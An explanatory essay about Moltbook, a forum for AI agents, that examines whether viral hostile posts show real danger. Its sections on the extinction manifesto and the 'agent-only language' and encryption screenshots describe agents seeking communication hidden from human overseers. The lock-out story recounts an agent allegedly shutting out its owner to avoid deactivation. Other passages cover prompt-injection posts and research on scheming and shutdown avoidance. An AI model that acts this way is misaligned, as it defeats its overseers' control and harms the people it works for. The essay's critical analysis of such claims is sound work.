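# Viral hostility from AI agents as a safety alarm: the costs of believing it and of dismissing it

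## Moltbook and the hostile posts that spread from it

Moltbook is an internet forum for AI agents, software assistants that run on language models. As on Reddit, agents post on topic boards, comment on one another's posts and vote them up or down. Humans are meant only to watch. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026. By the end of that week, people were sharing screenshots in which agents called for human extinction or proposed ways to talk without humans listening in. Some readers took these as a safety alarm, an early public sign of AI systems turning against the people who run them. Others suspected that people had written or staged the posts. Both groups were mostly reacting to the same few screenshots, and few people in either knew which model had produced the words or what its owner had told it to do.

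### What an AI agent is

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text, and a chatbot adds little more than a window to type in. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and memory so that it can act over many steps with little supervision. The model writes a command, such as a request to open a file or fetch a web page. The surrounding software runs the command and returns the result to the model as text, and the model writes the next command. By repeating this loop, an agent can clear an inbox, book a flight or post on a forum.

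Most agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, free software by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger that had been called Clawdbot and Moltbot in the weeks before. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, from the Bau Lab at Northeastern University, says these agents differ from chatbots because they persist, with their own workspace, files and memory, and keep running whether or not anyone is talking to them. OpenClaw runs on the owner's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram. The owner also chooses the language model, from Anthropic, OpenAI or another developer, so two OpenClaw agents can use quite different models.

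OpenClaw agents sound different from one another largely because of a text file called SOUL.md, the persona file, which is one of several files OpenClaw keeps for each agent. The owner can write anything in it. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, a starter version, opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Later instructions tell the agent to have opinions, to disagree, and to find things amusing or boring. In normal sessions the software inserts this file into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it writes anything. The model by itself carries nothing over from one session to the next, so the files have to supply both its memory and its temperament. For owners who find their agent bland, OpenClaw's documentation provides a message to paste in that tells the agent to rewrite its own persona file. The first instruction in that message begins with "You have opinions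 now. Strong ones."

The template lets the agent revise its persona file as it goes along, with only a request that it tell its owner. This complicates tracing a post later, because the persona may be the owner's work, the model's, or a mixture that has changed over time, and an outsider who sees only the posts can't tell which.

In *When Agents Talk*, a study of Moltbook posts, the company 10a Labs (2026) attributed the agents' behavior mostly to their owners. People write the files that set what an agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up, and 10a Labs judged the resulting agents closer to "directed personas than independent actors". But it added that once an agent is running, it keeps posting and replying to other agents, which can lead to outcomes that no one person controls.

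### How a post reaches the site

*Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026), written two days after the launch, describes how an agent joins. The owner sends the agent one message with a link to a page of instructions. Following them, the agent downloads a few files, registers an account by sending commands to Moltbook's server, and gives its owner a link for claiming the account. The owner confirms the claim with a public post on the social network X. The agent also adds an entry to its list of recurring tasks, so that about every four hours it fetches another page from Moltbook and follows whatever is on it. It can then post without anyone prompting it.

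Agents do all this through an application programming interface, or API, which is a set of addresses where a server accepts requests from other programs. A request to publish a post carries the text and a secret key that identifies the account. A person can send the same request by hand or with a short script. Wiz, a cloud-security company, established this in *Hacking Moltbook* and found that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI. In February, Moltbook added a test, a puzzle that language models can solve faster than people. According to 10a Labs, a person can get past it manually or by giving it to a language model.

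Moltbook had a larger security hole in its first days. Wiz found that anyone who looked through the code of the site's web pages could access its database. The database held every registered agent's keys, which a stranger could use to post as any of them. Strangers could also rewrite existing posts, and a Wiz researcher confirmed this by changing a live one. Moltbook blocked the rewriting at 00:44 UTC on 1 February, when some of the most alarming screenshots were already public. Wiz described no tampering apart from its own test, but said the hole called into question the integrity of every post, vote and score from that period.

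A post under an agent's name could have come about in several ways. A model might have written it with no prompting beyond the joining instructions. It might also have been playing a villain described in its persona file, or following its owner's request for something shocking. Or a person might have typed the post. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, told the Associated Press that Moltbook contained some human text, some AI text, and "some kind of middle thing" in which a person steers and a model writes (Huamani, 2026, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*). Determining how a particular post was produced requires its provenance, or traceable origin, but a screenshot shows almost nothing about which model, instructions and person were involved or what anyone edited.

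### How many agents, and how many people

Moltbook's own counter showed 32,912 agents when Willison looked on 30 January. By 2 February, according to Live Science's *What is Moltbook?*, the site was claiming more than 1.5 million. Wiz found that those 1.5 million agents had only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per person.

Even that average is a bit misleading. The site didn't limit registrations, and Gal Nagli, head of threat exposure at Wiz, told Huamani that he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts. If the counter included them, they made up about two thirds of the advertised population, and the other accounts average closer to 30 agents per owner.

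Registered accounts also may never post. 10a Labs collected 228,684 posts from the first seventeen days and found that they came from about 39,500 accounts. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) used a much larger collection, with over 4 million posts and 19 million comments, and counted roughly 185,000 active agents, which is still a large number but far smaller than the counter suggested.

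Most of the discussion on Moltbook was dull. When 10a Labs grouped the most-commented posts by topic, the largest group was about keeping memory intact across sessions, followed by complaints about the site's scoring system. Willison's examples from the first days include an agent explaining how its owner had let it operate an Android phone. Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, and the site is still running. By June it listed nearly 2.9 million registered agents and described 206,839 of them as human-verified.

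### The three items that carried the alarm

Here, a hostile post is a public message from an agent's account that threatens people, calls for their removal or proposes hiding from them. Of the three items that spread furthest, two fit this definition and the third is a story about something an agent did.

The best known is "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", which an account named "evil" had posted by 31 January. Its four articles, titled The Human Plague, Shatter the Cage, The Final Deletion and The World of Steel, set out a plan for "total human extinction". According to the technology site nextpit's summary, the manifesto's grounds are that people destroy the environment, are greedy and weak, and keep AI in something like slavery. The Express Tribune's *Moltbook* quotes the line "Humans are made of rot and greed", and The Standard's *AI social network Moltbook hosts 15m bots* quotes "We are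 not tools. We are the new gods."

The manifesto collected tens of thousands of upvotes but little discussion, and one agent replied that it was "giving edgy teenager energy". The votes deserve little weight. In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, the blogger Scott Alexander pointed to a different post with 316,416 upvotes, more than the number of agents he believed the site had, and concluded that the account's owner must have found a way to fake upvotes.

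The second item was a group of screenshots about privacy. Some showed agents discussing an "agent-only language" for talking "without human oversight", as Landymore reported in *Alarm Grows as Social Network Entirely for AI Starts Plotting Against Humans*. In another, an agent proposed encrypting what agents told each other, so that neither the site's server nor "the humans" could read it.

These posts contain no threat, but they worried people because reading what AI systems write to one another is a practical way to catch them misbehaving. Zvi Mowshowitz's round-up *Welcome to Moltbook* reproduces a passage in which Alexander recalled that the outcome of the forecast scenario *AI 2027* depends partly on whether agents have to communicate in a form that people can watch, which they must do only in the better branch. Moltbook already had private messages, but anyone could read them. Wiz found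 4,060 such conversations between agents stored unencrypted in the open database.

The third item is the tale of an agent that locked out its owner. Kat Woods, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, gives the fullest version, which *Welcome to Moltbook* quotes at length. In her account, an owner gave his agent, which posted as u/sam_altman, the goal "save the environment". The agent flooded Moltbook with long-winded comments urging other agents to save water by writing less. People complained to the owner on X, but when he tried to stop the agent, he could no longer get into his accounts. As his pleas for help grew more frantic, the agent posted that it had shut him out because the risk of deactivation was "Unacceptable". A friend ended the episode by unplugging the Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, on which the agent was running.

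If that happened as told, it matters more than the manifesto because it involves an agent acting against its owner and resisting shutdown. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, retold the story in its *AI Safety Newsletter #68*, writing that the agent "allegedly" locked the human out. All three items were later disputed.

### Two ways to be wrong about a hostile post

Someone who sees a post like these has to decide whether to share it as a warning, and either choice can be a mistake. A false alarm is a public warning about a danger that doesn't exist. For example, a campaigner might tell a large following that agents have begun to plot, when a bored owner had scripted the posts. A miss is a real danger that nobody warned about, or that somebody warned about but nobody heeded. An agent might announce that it will copy itself to another server, and then do so after readers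 have dismissed the post as one more bot being edgy.

Avoiding one of these errors tends to make the other more likely. Someone who shares a post only after fully tracing its origin will raise very few false alarms. But posts on Moltbook were hard to trace, so that person would also have stayed quiet about a genuine case.

Part of the difficulty is that it is easy to confuse a statement of intent with a disposition. A statement of intent is anything an AI system writes about what it wants or plans to do, such as "I will send the invoice on Friday." A disposition is a model's stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, whatever role someone has given it. For example, a model has a disposition to misreport its work if it reports failed software tests as passed whether its persona file makes it a pirate, a rabbi or an office assistant.

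The pirate and the rabbi are real accounts that Alexander found on Moltbook. He attributed both to owners who had given their agents a silly prompt. The pirate talk would presumably stop if the owner deleted the prompt, but a disposition would remain. That disposition might never appear in a statement of intent, since a model can misreport its test results for months without writing that it plans to.

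The people frightened by the manifesto feared that the hostility belonged to the model and would persist in its next job, perhaps one with access to somebody's email and bank account. They based this fear on a statement of intent from an account named "evil", without having seen the persona file.

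## How much a hostile post reveals about the agent that posted it

The "TOTAL PURGE" manifesto would read the same whether a person typed it or a language model wrote it unprompted. How much it should worry anyone about the model depends on which of these happened, or whether it was something in between.

### Where a hostile post can come from

The simplest possibility is that a person typed the hostile post and no model was involved, in which case the post is evidence only about that person.

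A person may have told the agent to write something that would scare people. In that case, the model produced the text, and the post shows that it will write this kind of thing on request, which its developer may want to know. But writing a hostile post on request is about as weak a sign of malice as writing a villain's speech is for a screenwriter.

An owner can write once in a persona file that the agent despises people, and the agent can then post hostile messages for weeks without being asked again, which looks spontaneous from outside. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a file can change what an agent posts. The researchers ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. Four of the agents used the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and differed only in their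 persona files. "Oracle", which was instructed to speak rarely, averaged 9 words per post or comment, while "Explainer" averaged 261. "Contrarian" used about 33 phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences, against 11 for an agent with the default file. Among agents with the default file but different models, average length ranged from 96 to 216 words, and disagreement from 14 to 20 phrases per 100 sentences.

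So the model mattered, but less than the file. The experiment was small, with one agent per persona, and the prompt that activated the persona agents included a reminder to "engage per your SOUL.md personality", which the agents with swapped models didn't get. None of the personas was hostile to people, and a model might not follow a file that called for hostility. Still, a page of text tripled an agent's rate of disagreement while the model stayed the same.

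Sometimes the setting suggests hostility even though nobody asks for it. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that turn on their makers, and a forum where AI agents talk while humans watch could be the opening scene of one. The philosopher Holly Lewis saw something similar well before Moltbook. In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) recounts making a character in July 2024 on Butterflies, a social app for AI characters, and designing it to apply existentialism to itself. It began by posting selfies in a beret. Within hours it had drifted into playing a malevolent AI that had to destroy cities with drones and malicious code. It kept up the role even though, as Lewis pointed out, it couldn't write the simplest Python program correctly.

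Moltbook encouraged this by suggesting in its instructions that agents "start a discussion about AI/agent life". A hostile post produced this way shows which characters the model adopts when its instructions are vague. An agent could do damage while playing such a character, but the post doesn't show that the model would behave the same way in a different role.

That leaves a disposition in the model, the only origin that would justify fearing that the model will also be hostile in its next job. One way to look for a disposition is to change the instructions and see what stays the same. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) did a version of this for all of Moltbook, using archived copies of the site's instruction files to identify six changes over 40 days and comparing the agents' behavior before and after each. Posting volume and spam changed with the instructions.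 A flattering tone, a uniform vocabulary and near-identical self-descriptions persisted through all six changes, and the paper attributes them to the models. Hostility to people isn't among these persistent habits, but none of the six changes was designed to test for it.

### What a single post is worth as evidence

A post can fit several of these origins, so it helps to ask how much more strongly it supports one than another. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

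Suppose that 1% of the agents on a site run on a model with a hostile disposition. This is the prior, the probability that a given agent is hostile before anyone has read its posts. Suppose also that hostile agents are twice as likely as harmless ones to publish something like the manifesto, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Out of 10,000 agents, 100 are hostile and 9,900 are harmless. If 4% of the hostile agents and 2% of the harmless ones each publish one such post, there will be 4 posts from hostile agents and 198 from harmless ones. The probability that a given one of these 202 posts came from a hostile agent is 4 in 202, or just under 2%. This is the posterior, the probability that the agent is hostile after seeing its post.

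The same calculation is quicker in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Here the prior odds are 1 to 99, and multiplying by 2 gives 2 to 99, which is again about 2%.

A call for human extinction is more frightening than a rude remark, but it is stronger evidence that an agent is hostile only if harmless agents produce it more rarely relative to hostile ones. To raise the probability of hostility from 1% to 50%, hostile agents would have to be 99 times as likely as harmless ones to write the post. It is hard to think of a post that would meet that threshold on a site where owners write villainous personas for their agents for fun.

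The ratio depends on the post's origin. If the owner of "evil" put the manifesto's views in the persona file, an agent with a harmless model would probably have published it too, and the ratio is close to 1. It could even fall below 1, because a capable model with hostile aims might work out that announcing them would get it shut down. The agents that post manifestos would then be the less worrying ones. The 1% and the 2 are illustrations, and nobody has measured either for Moltbook.

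People picked the manifesto out of a very large number of posts and passed it on. This selection makes it even weaker evidence than it would be if the reader had come across it at random, as assumed so far. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied an archive of 137,485 posts from Moltbook's first nine days. If every model on the site were harmless, and jokes, role-play and chance made 1 post in 10,000 hostile, the archive would still contain about 14 hostile posts. If the posts were independent, the probability of finding none would be about one in a million.

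Somebody was practically certain to find a post calling for human extinction, whether or not any model had a hostile disposition, so finding one has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1. Someone then shares a screenshot of the worst of the 14, and the people who see it don't see the other 137,000 posts.

The number of hostile posts can be more informative than the existence of one. If we would expect 14 by chance and there are 600, the excess needs an explanation. But people could have told the agents to write them, so a count is of little use without some idea of who was behind the accounts.

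### What the timing of posts can reveal

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to tell whether agents posted on their own or were prompted by people, and it relies mainly on the timing of posts. In Moltbook's first week, an OpenClaw agent left to itself checked the site about every four hours, so its posts should come at fairly even intervals. Human prompting should make the intervals uneven, because people prompt their agents whenever they feel like it.

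To measure this, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between each account's posts, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. An account whose posts come 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours apart scores about 0.2, while one with gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 14 and 9 hours scores a little over 1. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as mixed.

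The data covered fourteen days, with 226,938 posts from 55,932 accounts. Li classified the 9,838 accounts that had posted at least five times, labelling 15.3% of them autonomous, 54.8% human-influenced and 29.9% mixed. The other 82% of accounts had posted too little to classify, so those labelled human-influenced were a little under 10% of the total.

Li used an outage to check the method. After Wiz found the open database, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset every account's key, so agents could post again only once their owners had reconnected them. Li reasoned that accounts with an attentive person behind them would come back first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

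Li then looked at six viral themes: claims of consciousness, the lobster religion "Crustafarianism", anti-human manifestos, cryptocurrency promotion, secret languages, and agents' talk of "my human". For each, Li searched for the earliest post containing certain keywords and checked the timing of that account's posts. None of the six began with a clearly autonomous account. The first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from irregular accounts. The first anti-human post, at 01:01 UTC on 30 January, came from an account with a score of 0.881, in the mixed range.

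Li's main evidence on the anti-human posts is that they fell from 0.43% of posts before the outage to 0.06% afterward, the steepest drop of the six themes. Li concluded that these posts had depended on people, and that the manifestos were probably staged by humans through AI agents.

That may well be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Timing scores were available for only four of the six first posters. Of the accounts Li could classify, 84.7% were not autonomous, so even if autonomous accounts were as likely as any others to start a craze, the chance of finding none among four would be 0.847 to the fourth power, or about 51%. The headline finding therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most about 2, like that of the post in the worked case.

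The drop after the outage is more impressive, though it has other possible causes. "My human" posts also fell, from 17.2% to 4.4%, and Li attributes that fall to a disruption to the site's own posting suggestions, not to owners who had stopped prompting. The mix of accounts changed too, and casual social posts fell by about 60%. The keywords, which include "humans are" and "obsolete", are also broad enough to catch a post saying that humans are kind or that a software library is obsolete. Because Li traced the first post that matched the keywords, the result doesn't show who ran the account called "evil".

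The bigger difficulty is that irregular timing doesn't have to mean a person stepped in. Li acknowledges that an account might also post unevenly because the site was more interesting at some times than at others, or because the machine running the agent had technical trouble. The agent also decides at each scheduled check whether to post. An agent that checks the site every four hours and posts at one check in four, at random, would score about 0.87, almost exactly the score of the first anti-human poster.

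Zerhoudi and colleagues give two more reasons for caution. On 5 February, in the middle of Li's fourteen days, Moltbook changed its instructions to have agents check in every 30 minutes instead of every four hours, so an agent that followed both schedules would look irregular. They also measured the 100 most active accounts still running at the end of their own study. Of these, 99 had irregular timing but were plainly automated, often acting several times a second and then going quiet.

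The outage itself can distort the scores. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, with twenty such gaps plus one of 44 hours when the site was down, scores above 1.4. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but not the outage gap, so this agent would count as human-influenced only because it posted both before and after the outage. This would also undermine the check, since many of the accounts that came straight back would have that gap in their record.

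Li's paper also has smaller inconsistencies. Li reports in one passage that human-influenced accounts returned first, and in another that the scheduled agents did. The methods section dates the start of the outage to 31 January, which would make it 68 hours long, but *When Agents Talk* logged posts from later that evening. The date is probably a slip, since a start on 1 February would fit. Li did the work in under three weeks with heavy use of AI coding tools, and warns that errors may remain.

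Some independent evidence suggests that people were closely involved. Zhang and colleagues found that activity on Moltbook peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, although agents don't sleep. They took this as a sign that owners were running most agents interactively. But the pattern would look much the same if agents were running on laptops that people shut at night.

Even a perfect version of Li's timing method could only distinguish a person at the keyboard from an agent on a schedule. An agent with a hateful persona file keeps to its schedule as well as any other, so someone would have to see the file to tell whether the hostility came from it or from the agent's own disposition.

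### Why two counts of the same site disagree

Zhang and colleagues used keywords to search for posts about people in an archive of posts by 27,269 agents, covering 28 January to 5 February. They found 13,644 pro-human posts (9.92% of the total) and 646 anti-human ones (0.47%), a ratio of about 21 to 1. They describe the anti-human posts as marginal and often satirical.

An earlier report gave a very different impression. *Risk Assessment Report* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026), from the Simula research laboratory in Oslo, covered the first few days and rated Moltbook "CRITICAL", the top of its scale. Zerhoudi and colleagues later summarized it as identifying "widespread anti-human sentiment". Yet the two studies drew on the same archive, which Riegler and Gautam had built.

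The dates are part of the explanation. Riegler and Gautam studied 19,802 posts from 28 to 31 January, when the site went viral and many newcomers joined. They found that the emotional tone of the posts fell by 43% over this period. Zhang and colleagues included the same days and most of the following week, which gave them about seven times as many posts.

A risk rating depends on how bad the worst things are, so a handful of posts can justify a high one. Riegler and Gautam put prompt injection at the top of their list, which means hiding instructions in a text so that an AI system reading it will carry them out. They found 506 posts that tried this, 2.6% of the total. Such posts are a real danger to an agent with access to somebody's email, even if nobody on the site is hostile to humans. Their evidence of anti-human rhetoric was four posts from three accounts, which they listed because of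 their very high scores. By their own measure, two thirds of all posts were positive in tone. The report warned about the "normalization of anti-human rhetoric" but didn't estimate how common such rhetoric was, so its evidence doesn't support the word "widespread".

The scores were also unreliable. Riegler and Gautam recorded 65,306 upvotes for the manifesto and acknowledged that someone might have manipulated the voting. The same post has a score of 190 in later data from Zhang and colleagues. Agents can't have voted it down that far, because Zerhoudi and colleagues found only 19,340 downvotes across all the posts they collected over 40 days. Presumably Moltbook removed fake votes or reset the count.

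A few accounts could also greatly skew the overall impression. One called "AdolfHitler" wrote 18 of the 21 comments that Riegler and Gautam flagged as manipulating other agents. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler said of the worst accounts, "This is not something the agents came up with on their own", and added that they had instructions to behave this way. The risk report doesn't reproduce those instructions, so he seems to have inferred them from the accounts' behavior.

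The four highest-scoring posts in Zhang and colleagues' rankings all urged agents to throw off human control or used similar "liberation" language. Three of them came from the accounts EnronEnjoyer, SlimeZone and MilkMan. Li had independently identified those three accounts and a fourth, WinWard, as a coordinated operation. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, and together the four accounts wrote about a third of all the comments Li collected in the first period. One person running a script may therefore have produced much of what looked like a mood spreading among agents.

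The June 2026 study *When Agents Talk* classed 18.28% of its 228,684 posts as harmful, but this total is a poor measure of hostility towards humans because it also includes insults, scams and attempts to steal passwords. It can therefore seem to support Riegler and Gautam's alarm over Zhang and colleagues' reassurance more than it does. The study counts anti-human rhetoric as "manipulative", a category that also covers flattery, appeals to fear and demands for obedience. That category accounts for 12.88% of posts, and the study gives no separate figure for anti-human rhetoric. The human reviewers and the automatic classifier also disagreed most often on this category. When the researchers grouped 4,943 heavily discussed posts by topic, 20 of them (0.4%) fell under "Humanity's Extinction and AI Control".

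The same study documents a flood of spam on 31 January. Two accounts that probably belonged to one operator published 5,295 copies of a message asking for upvotes, 4,999 of them within one minute. The message told readers to "do good not bad" and ended with "No more humans". A researcher who counted every copy as anti-human would get an anti-human share of 2.3% from this operator alone, about five times the figure in *Agents in the Wild* for the entire site.

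Hostility is also low by other measures. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), 1.59% of posts expressed anger and 0.33% disgust. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) compared the vocabulary of thousands of posts on Moltbook and Reddit and found over 75% less anger on Moltbook. These figures measure expressed emotion rather than counting hostile posts directly, so a calmly worded plan to eliminate humanity would score low on both.

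The 21-to-1 ratio is not evidence that the models are friendly. Moltbook's instructions suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today", and agents that did so would have increased the number of warm posts about people. Posts written to order are weak evidence about a model, whether they are warm or hostile.

### Which posts readers took for the real AI

Readers had a rough method for deciding which posts were authentic. *Moltbook and the AI Alignment Problem*, an essay from the weeks when cryptocurrency advertising was taking over the site, describes people complaining that "bots" had drowned out the "real AI". They used "real AI" for agents that threatened their owners, worried about surveillance or invented secret languages, and "bots" for those selling coins, though both were programs acting on somebody's instructions. According to the essay, people expect a frightening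 future from AI, so threats and plots seemed in character, whereas they already knew crypto salesmen from other social networks.

Readers add another layer of selection when they dismiss advertising as fake. Riegler and Gautam counted cryptocurrency content in 19.3% of posts, about forty times the share of anti-human posts in *Agents in the Wild*. Setting the advertising aside left readers with a much more sinister picture of the site than the agents' posts as a whole would have given. Promotional wording also doesn't seem to be a reliable sign that a post is fake. Li found practically no association between irregular posting times and wording that looked promotional or made a show of being an AI.

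The two kinds of post sometimes came from the same account. Riegler and Gautam's anti-human examples came from three accounts, and two of these, Shellraiser and Shipyard, share their names with $SHELLRAISER and $SHIPYARD, which Riegler and Gautam list among the site's most popular coin launches. Shipyard's post on the anti-human list was titled "We Did Not Come Here to Obey", and the slogan for its coin was "No VCs. No presale. No permission."

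## Who repeated the alarming stories and who checked them

AI safety researchers and campaigners deserve blame for a false alarm only if they helped raise it. Many of the loudest commentators on Moltbook were technology celebrities and headline writers. The person who did most to debunk the screenshots about secret communication works for an institute that warns AI could kill everyone. But safety campaigners and newsletters helped spread the story of the agent that locked out its owner, and nobody has established whether the lockout happened.

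### The screenshots about private communication

Andrej Karpathy, a member of OpenAI's founding team with about 1.9 million followers on X, helped make these screenshots famous. He called the agents' behavior "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, and said the agents were discussing how to speak privately. "Takeoff" means a sudden, self-sustaining rise in AI ability. Casey Newton later reported in Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* that the screenshots Karpathy quoted were fake.

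Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) checked the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication and posted his findings on X on 31 January. He traced two to people marketing AI messaging apps. The third showed "a post that doesn't exist". Brown (2026), in *No, AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall on Moltbook*, identified the nonexistent post as the one proposing private communication, and reported that the one suggesting agents invent their own language came from an agent "owned by a guy who is marketing an AI-to-AI messaging app".

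These findings are useful but not conclusive. Moltbook was hard to search, and during those days strangers could rewrite posts through the open database, so a post that Stewart couldn't find may once have been there. Brown wrote only that it "may have never existed". In the case of the two advertisements, having a product to sell gives the owner a motive for writing the post but doesn't show that he wrote it. An agent that helps to build a messaging app all day might well bring up messaging unprompted. Alexander allowed for this with another agent, Otto, which promoted a product connected with its owner. He thought that, at best, Otto was an AI advertising the project it had been working on. A follow-up on X also reported that the owner of one of the "language" agents hadn't prompted its question, and that the agent said it only wanted a more efficient way to communicate.

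The agent behind the encryption post, eudaemon_0, replied to Karpathy that people had misunderstood. It said its owner could read everything it wrote, including its encrypted messages, and that the encryption was there to keep out third parties. It compared this to two people using the messaging app Signal, who aren't hiding from each other. The original post had called for channels that "not even the humans" could read, which is consistent with the reply if "the humans" meant the spectators and not the agents' owners.

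Alexander was reassured to learn that eudaemon_0's user had created its favorite messaging app. He took the episode for excessive loyalty rather than rebellion, perhaps with some direct human control. Mowshowitz read the agent's explanation and didn't feel much better. The explanation came from the same account as the original post, and by then the owner had a reason to calm people down, so someone who dismisses the post because a person may have written it can't rely on the explanation either.

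Stewart had introduced his findings with "A lot of the Moltbook stuff is fake", which one critic found well-intentioned but misleading. The critic argued that the encryption post was real, that the agent had been open about its owner's app, and that agents now had at least one tool for talking privately. As far as the critic could tell, each agent could also decide what to pass on to its owner. This contradicts eudaemon_0, which had written that its owner could read everything. But the critic was right that advertising the private channel didn't make it less private.

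Much of this disagreement is about the word "fake", which people used for posts that never existed, posts that a person wrote under an agent's name, and agents' posts that served as advertising. Stewart's evidence suggests that one screenshot showed a post that never existed and the other two showed advertising. It doesn't show that a person wrote any of the posts.

Stewart's claim also grew as others repeated it. 9to5Mac reported that he had looked into the more widely cited posts and found they were fake, but he had checked only three screenshots, all on one topic. Slashdot's *Moltbook, Reddit, and The Great AI-Bot Uprising That Wasn't*, a digest of newspaper coverage, reported that the marketers had posted the screenshots themselves, which Stewart hadn't claimed. He hadn't checked the extinction manifesto or the lock-out story.

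Stewart was more careful in an interview for Field's *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* (2026). He said that scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims of its own, "is a real thing that we should care about". He pointed to research in which OpenAI's models tried to avoid being shut down and Anthropic's seemed to behave differently when they knew they were being tested. But he said Moltbook was "just not a very clean experiment for observing AI behavior", because owners can steer their agents with prompts.

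### The charge that Stewart was protecting Anthropic

Stewart's post was also criticized by people who thought it understated the danger. Melinda Chu accused MIRI and effective altruists, members of a charitable movement with close ties to AI safety, of "minimizing" the affair because of Anthropic. The company had something to lose because many of the agents ran on its Claude models.

Mowshowitz called this bizarre. He replied that nobody was minimizing anything and that MIRI "would never shut up to protect Anthropic". He added that people worried about extinction were drawing attention to Moltbook. Alexander had rushed out a post written at 3:30 in the morning, and Mowshowitz was covering the site at length. "We love this", Mowshowitz wrote, because it was a wake-up call and a valuable experiment.

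The public record supports Mowshowitz about Stewart. When Field asked about the real evidence for scheming, Stewart named Anthropic's models as an example, which someone trying to shield the company would be unlikely to do. Stewart also worked for an institute that warns about AI, and genuine screenshots would have helped its case, so Stewart was arguing against its interest. But a reply to the accusation of bias included the awkward line "We love this", which shows that some people who fear AI were pleased that such stories were circulating. That is a reason for them to check the stories more strictly.

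### The agent that locked out its owner

Everything known about the lock-out comes from one person's posts and one agent's account. The owner, whom Alexander names as Waldemar, posted increasingly desperate messages on X, and Kat Woods arranged them into the story most people read.

Woods did try to check the story. She had seen the agent's spam on Moltbook herself, so she knew that the account was real, and she wrote to ask the owner whether the story was a hoax. He had announced a break from social media and hadn't replied when she published. She had a screenshot of the agent's post announcing the lock-out but couldn't find the original. She blamed the site's poor search and concluded that the story "looks real". Stewart had also failed to find the original of a screenshot, but he concluded that the post didn't exist. Both were partly guessing, because a missing original was weak evidence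 either way in Moltbook's first week.

Woods also wrote that, in safety tests, AI systems had tried to kill people to avoid deactivation, so locking somebody out of his accounts seemed "totally plausible". Those tests used simulated scenarios. They raise the prior probability that a model would resist being switched off, but they can't show that this one did.

Mowshowitz disagreed with her claim that nobody could make such a thing up. He guessed that the owner had engineered the incident to get attention and then partly lost control of it. The pseudonymous AI researcher janus had also suggested this explanation. Mowshowitz still thought the story was useful, because something like it could easily happen by accident and eventually would. He may be right, but if the lesson is the same whether or not the lock-out happened, it must rest on other evidence, and the story only illustrates it.

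Alexander didn't believe the story. "If this were real, it would be hilarious, but there's no way," he wrote in an addition to his post of 2 February. He argued that the episode would have required far more intelligence and agency than any other OpenClaw agent had shown, and that nobody prompts an agent with "save the environment". He called it performance art and asked Waldemar to stop.

His second reason is weak, because people prompt their agents with all sorts of things, and someone who wanted to see what would happen would choose just such a vague, grand goal. His first reason is better, but it applies to some parts of the story more than others. Waldemar complained, among other things, that he couldn't log in over SSH, the standard way to control a computer remotely. An agent with administrator rights can disable SSH with a command or two, which takes little intelligence. A cheap computer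 that is overloaded or has lost its connection will also refuse a login, even if no agent has interfered. It is much harder to believe that the agent foresaw its own deactivation, took over several of its owner's accounts to prevent it and then posted "Do not resist".

Even the descriptions of the spam differ. Woods wrote that the agent urged others to save water by being brief. janus, who had seen some of the comments, remembered people resenting the agent's hypocrisy about saving tokens, the units of text that models process. Alexander described the comments as attempted prompt injections meant to trick other agents into turning themselves off. An agent trying to save the environment could have posted either kind of comment, but the prompt injections sound more like a prank.

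The Raspberry Pi's login records and the agent's session files would probably settle the matter, but Waldemar doesn't seem to have published them. No confession seems to have surfaced either. The story's only witness has an interest in it, and part of it has an innocent technical explanation. It is more likely to be a prank than a rebellion, though nobody has proved that.

### How safety organizations retold it

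The Center for AI Safety listed the lock-out among "troubling agent behaviors" in a newsletter headlined "Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior". It added the word "allegedly" and warned after the list that it wasn't always clear whether a post came from an agent, a prankster or a person prompting an agent to appear disruptive. In the next paragraph, it called the results "a harbinger".

The caution was accurate but too general to help a reader much. The list also included the proposals for an agent-only language and encrypted channels, without mentioning Stewart's findings about such posts. The newsletter said that agents went through a "cryptographic verification process" and that humans weren't permitted to post, although Wiz found that the site had no way to distinguish an AI from a person with a script. A reader then asked how confident the Center was that the lock-out had happened, and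 whether there was "convincing evidence" that it wasn't a prank. The reader was right to ask, because "allegedly" didn't show whether the Center thought the story was probable or doubtful.

The Center may not have seen Alexander's objections, which could excuse part of this. Its newsletter reported nearly 14,000 topic boards on the site, while Newton, writing on 2 February, reported nearly 15,000, so the Center was probably writing at about the same time as Alexander.

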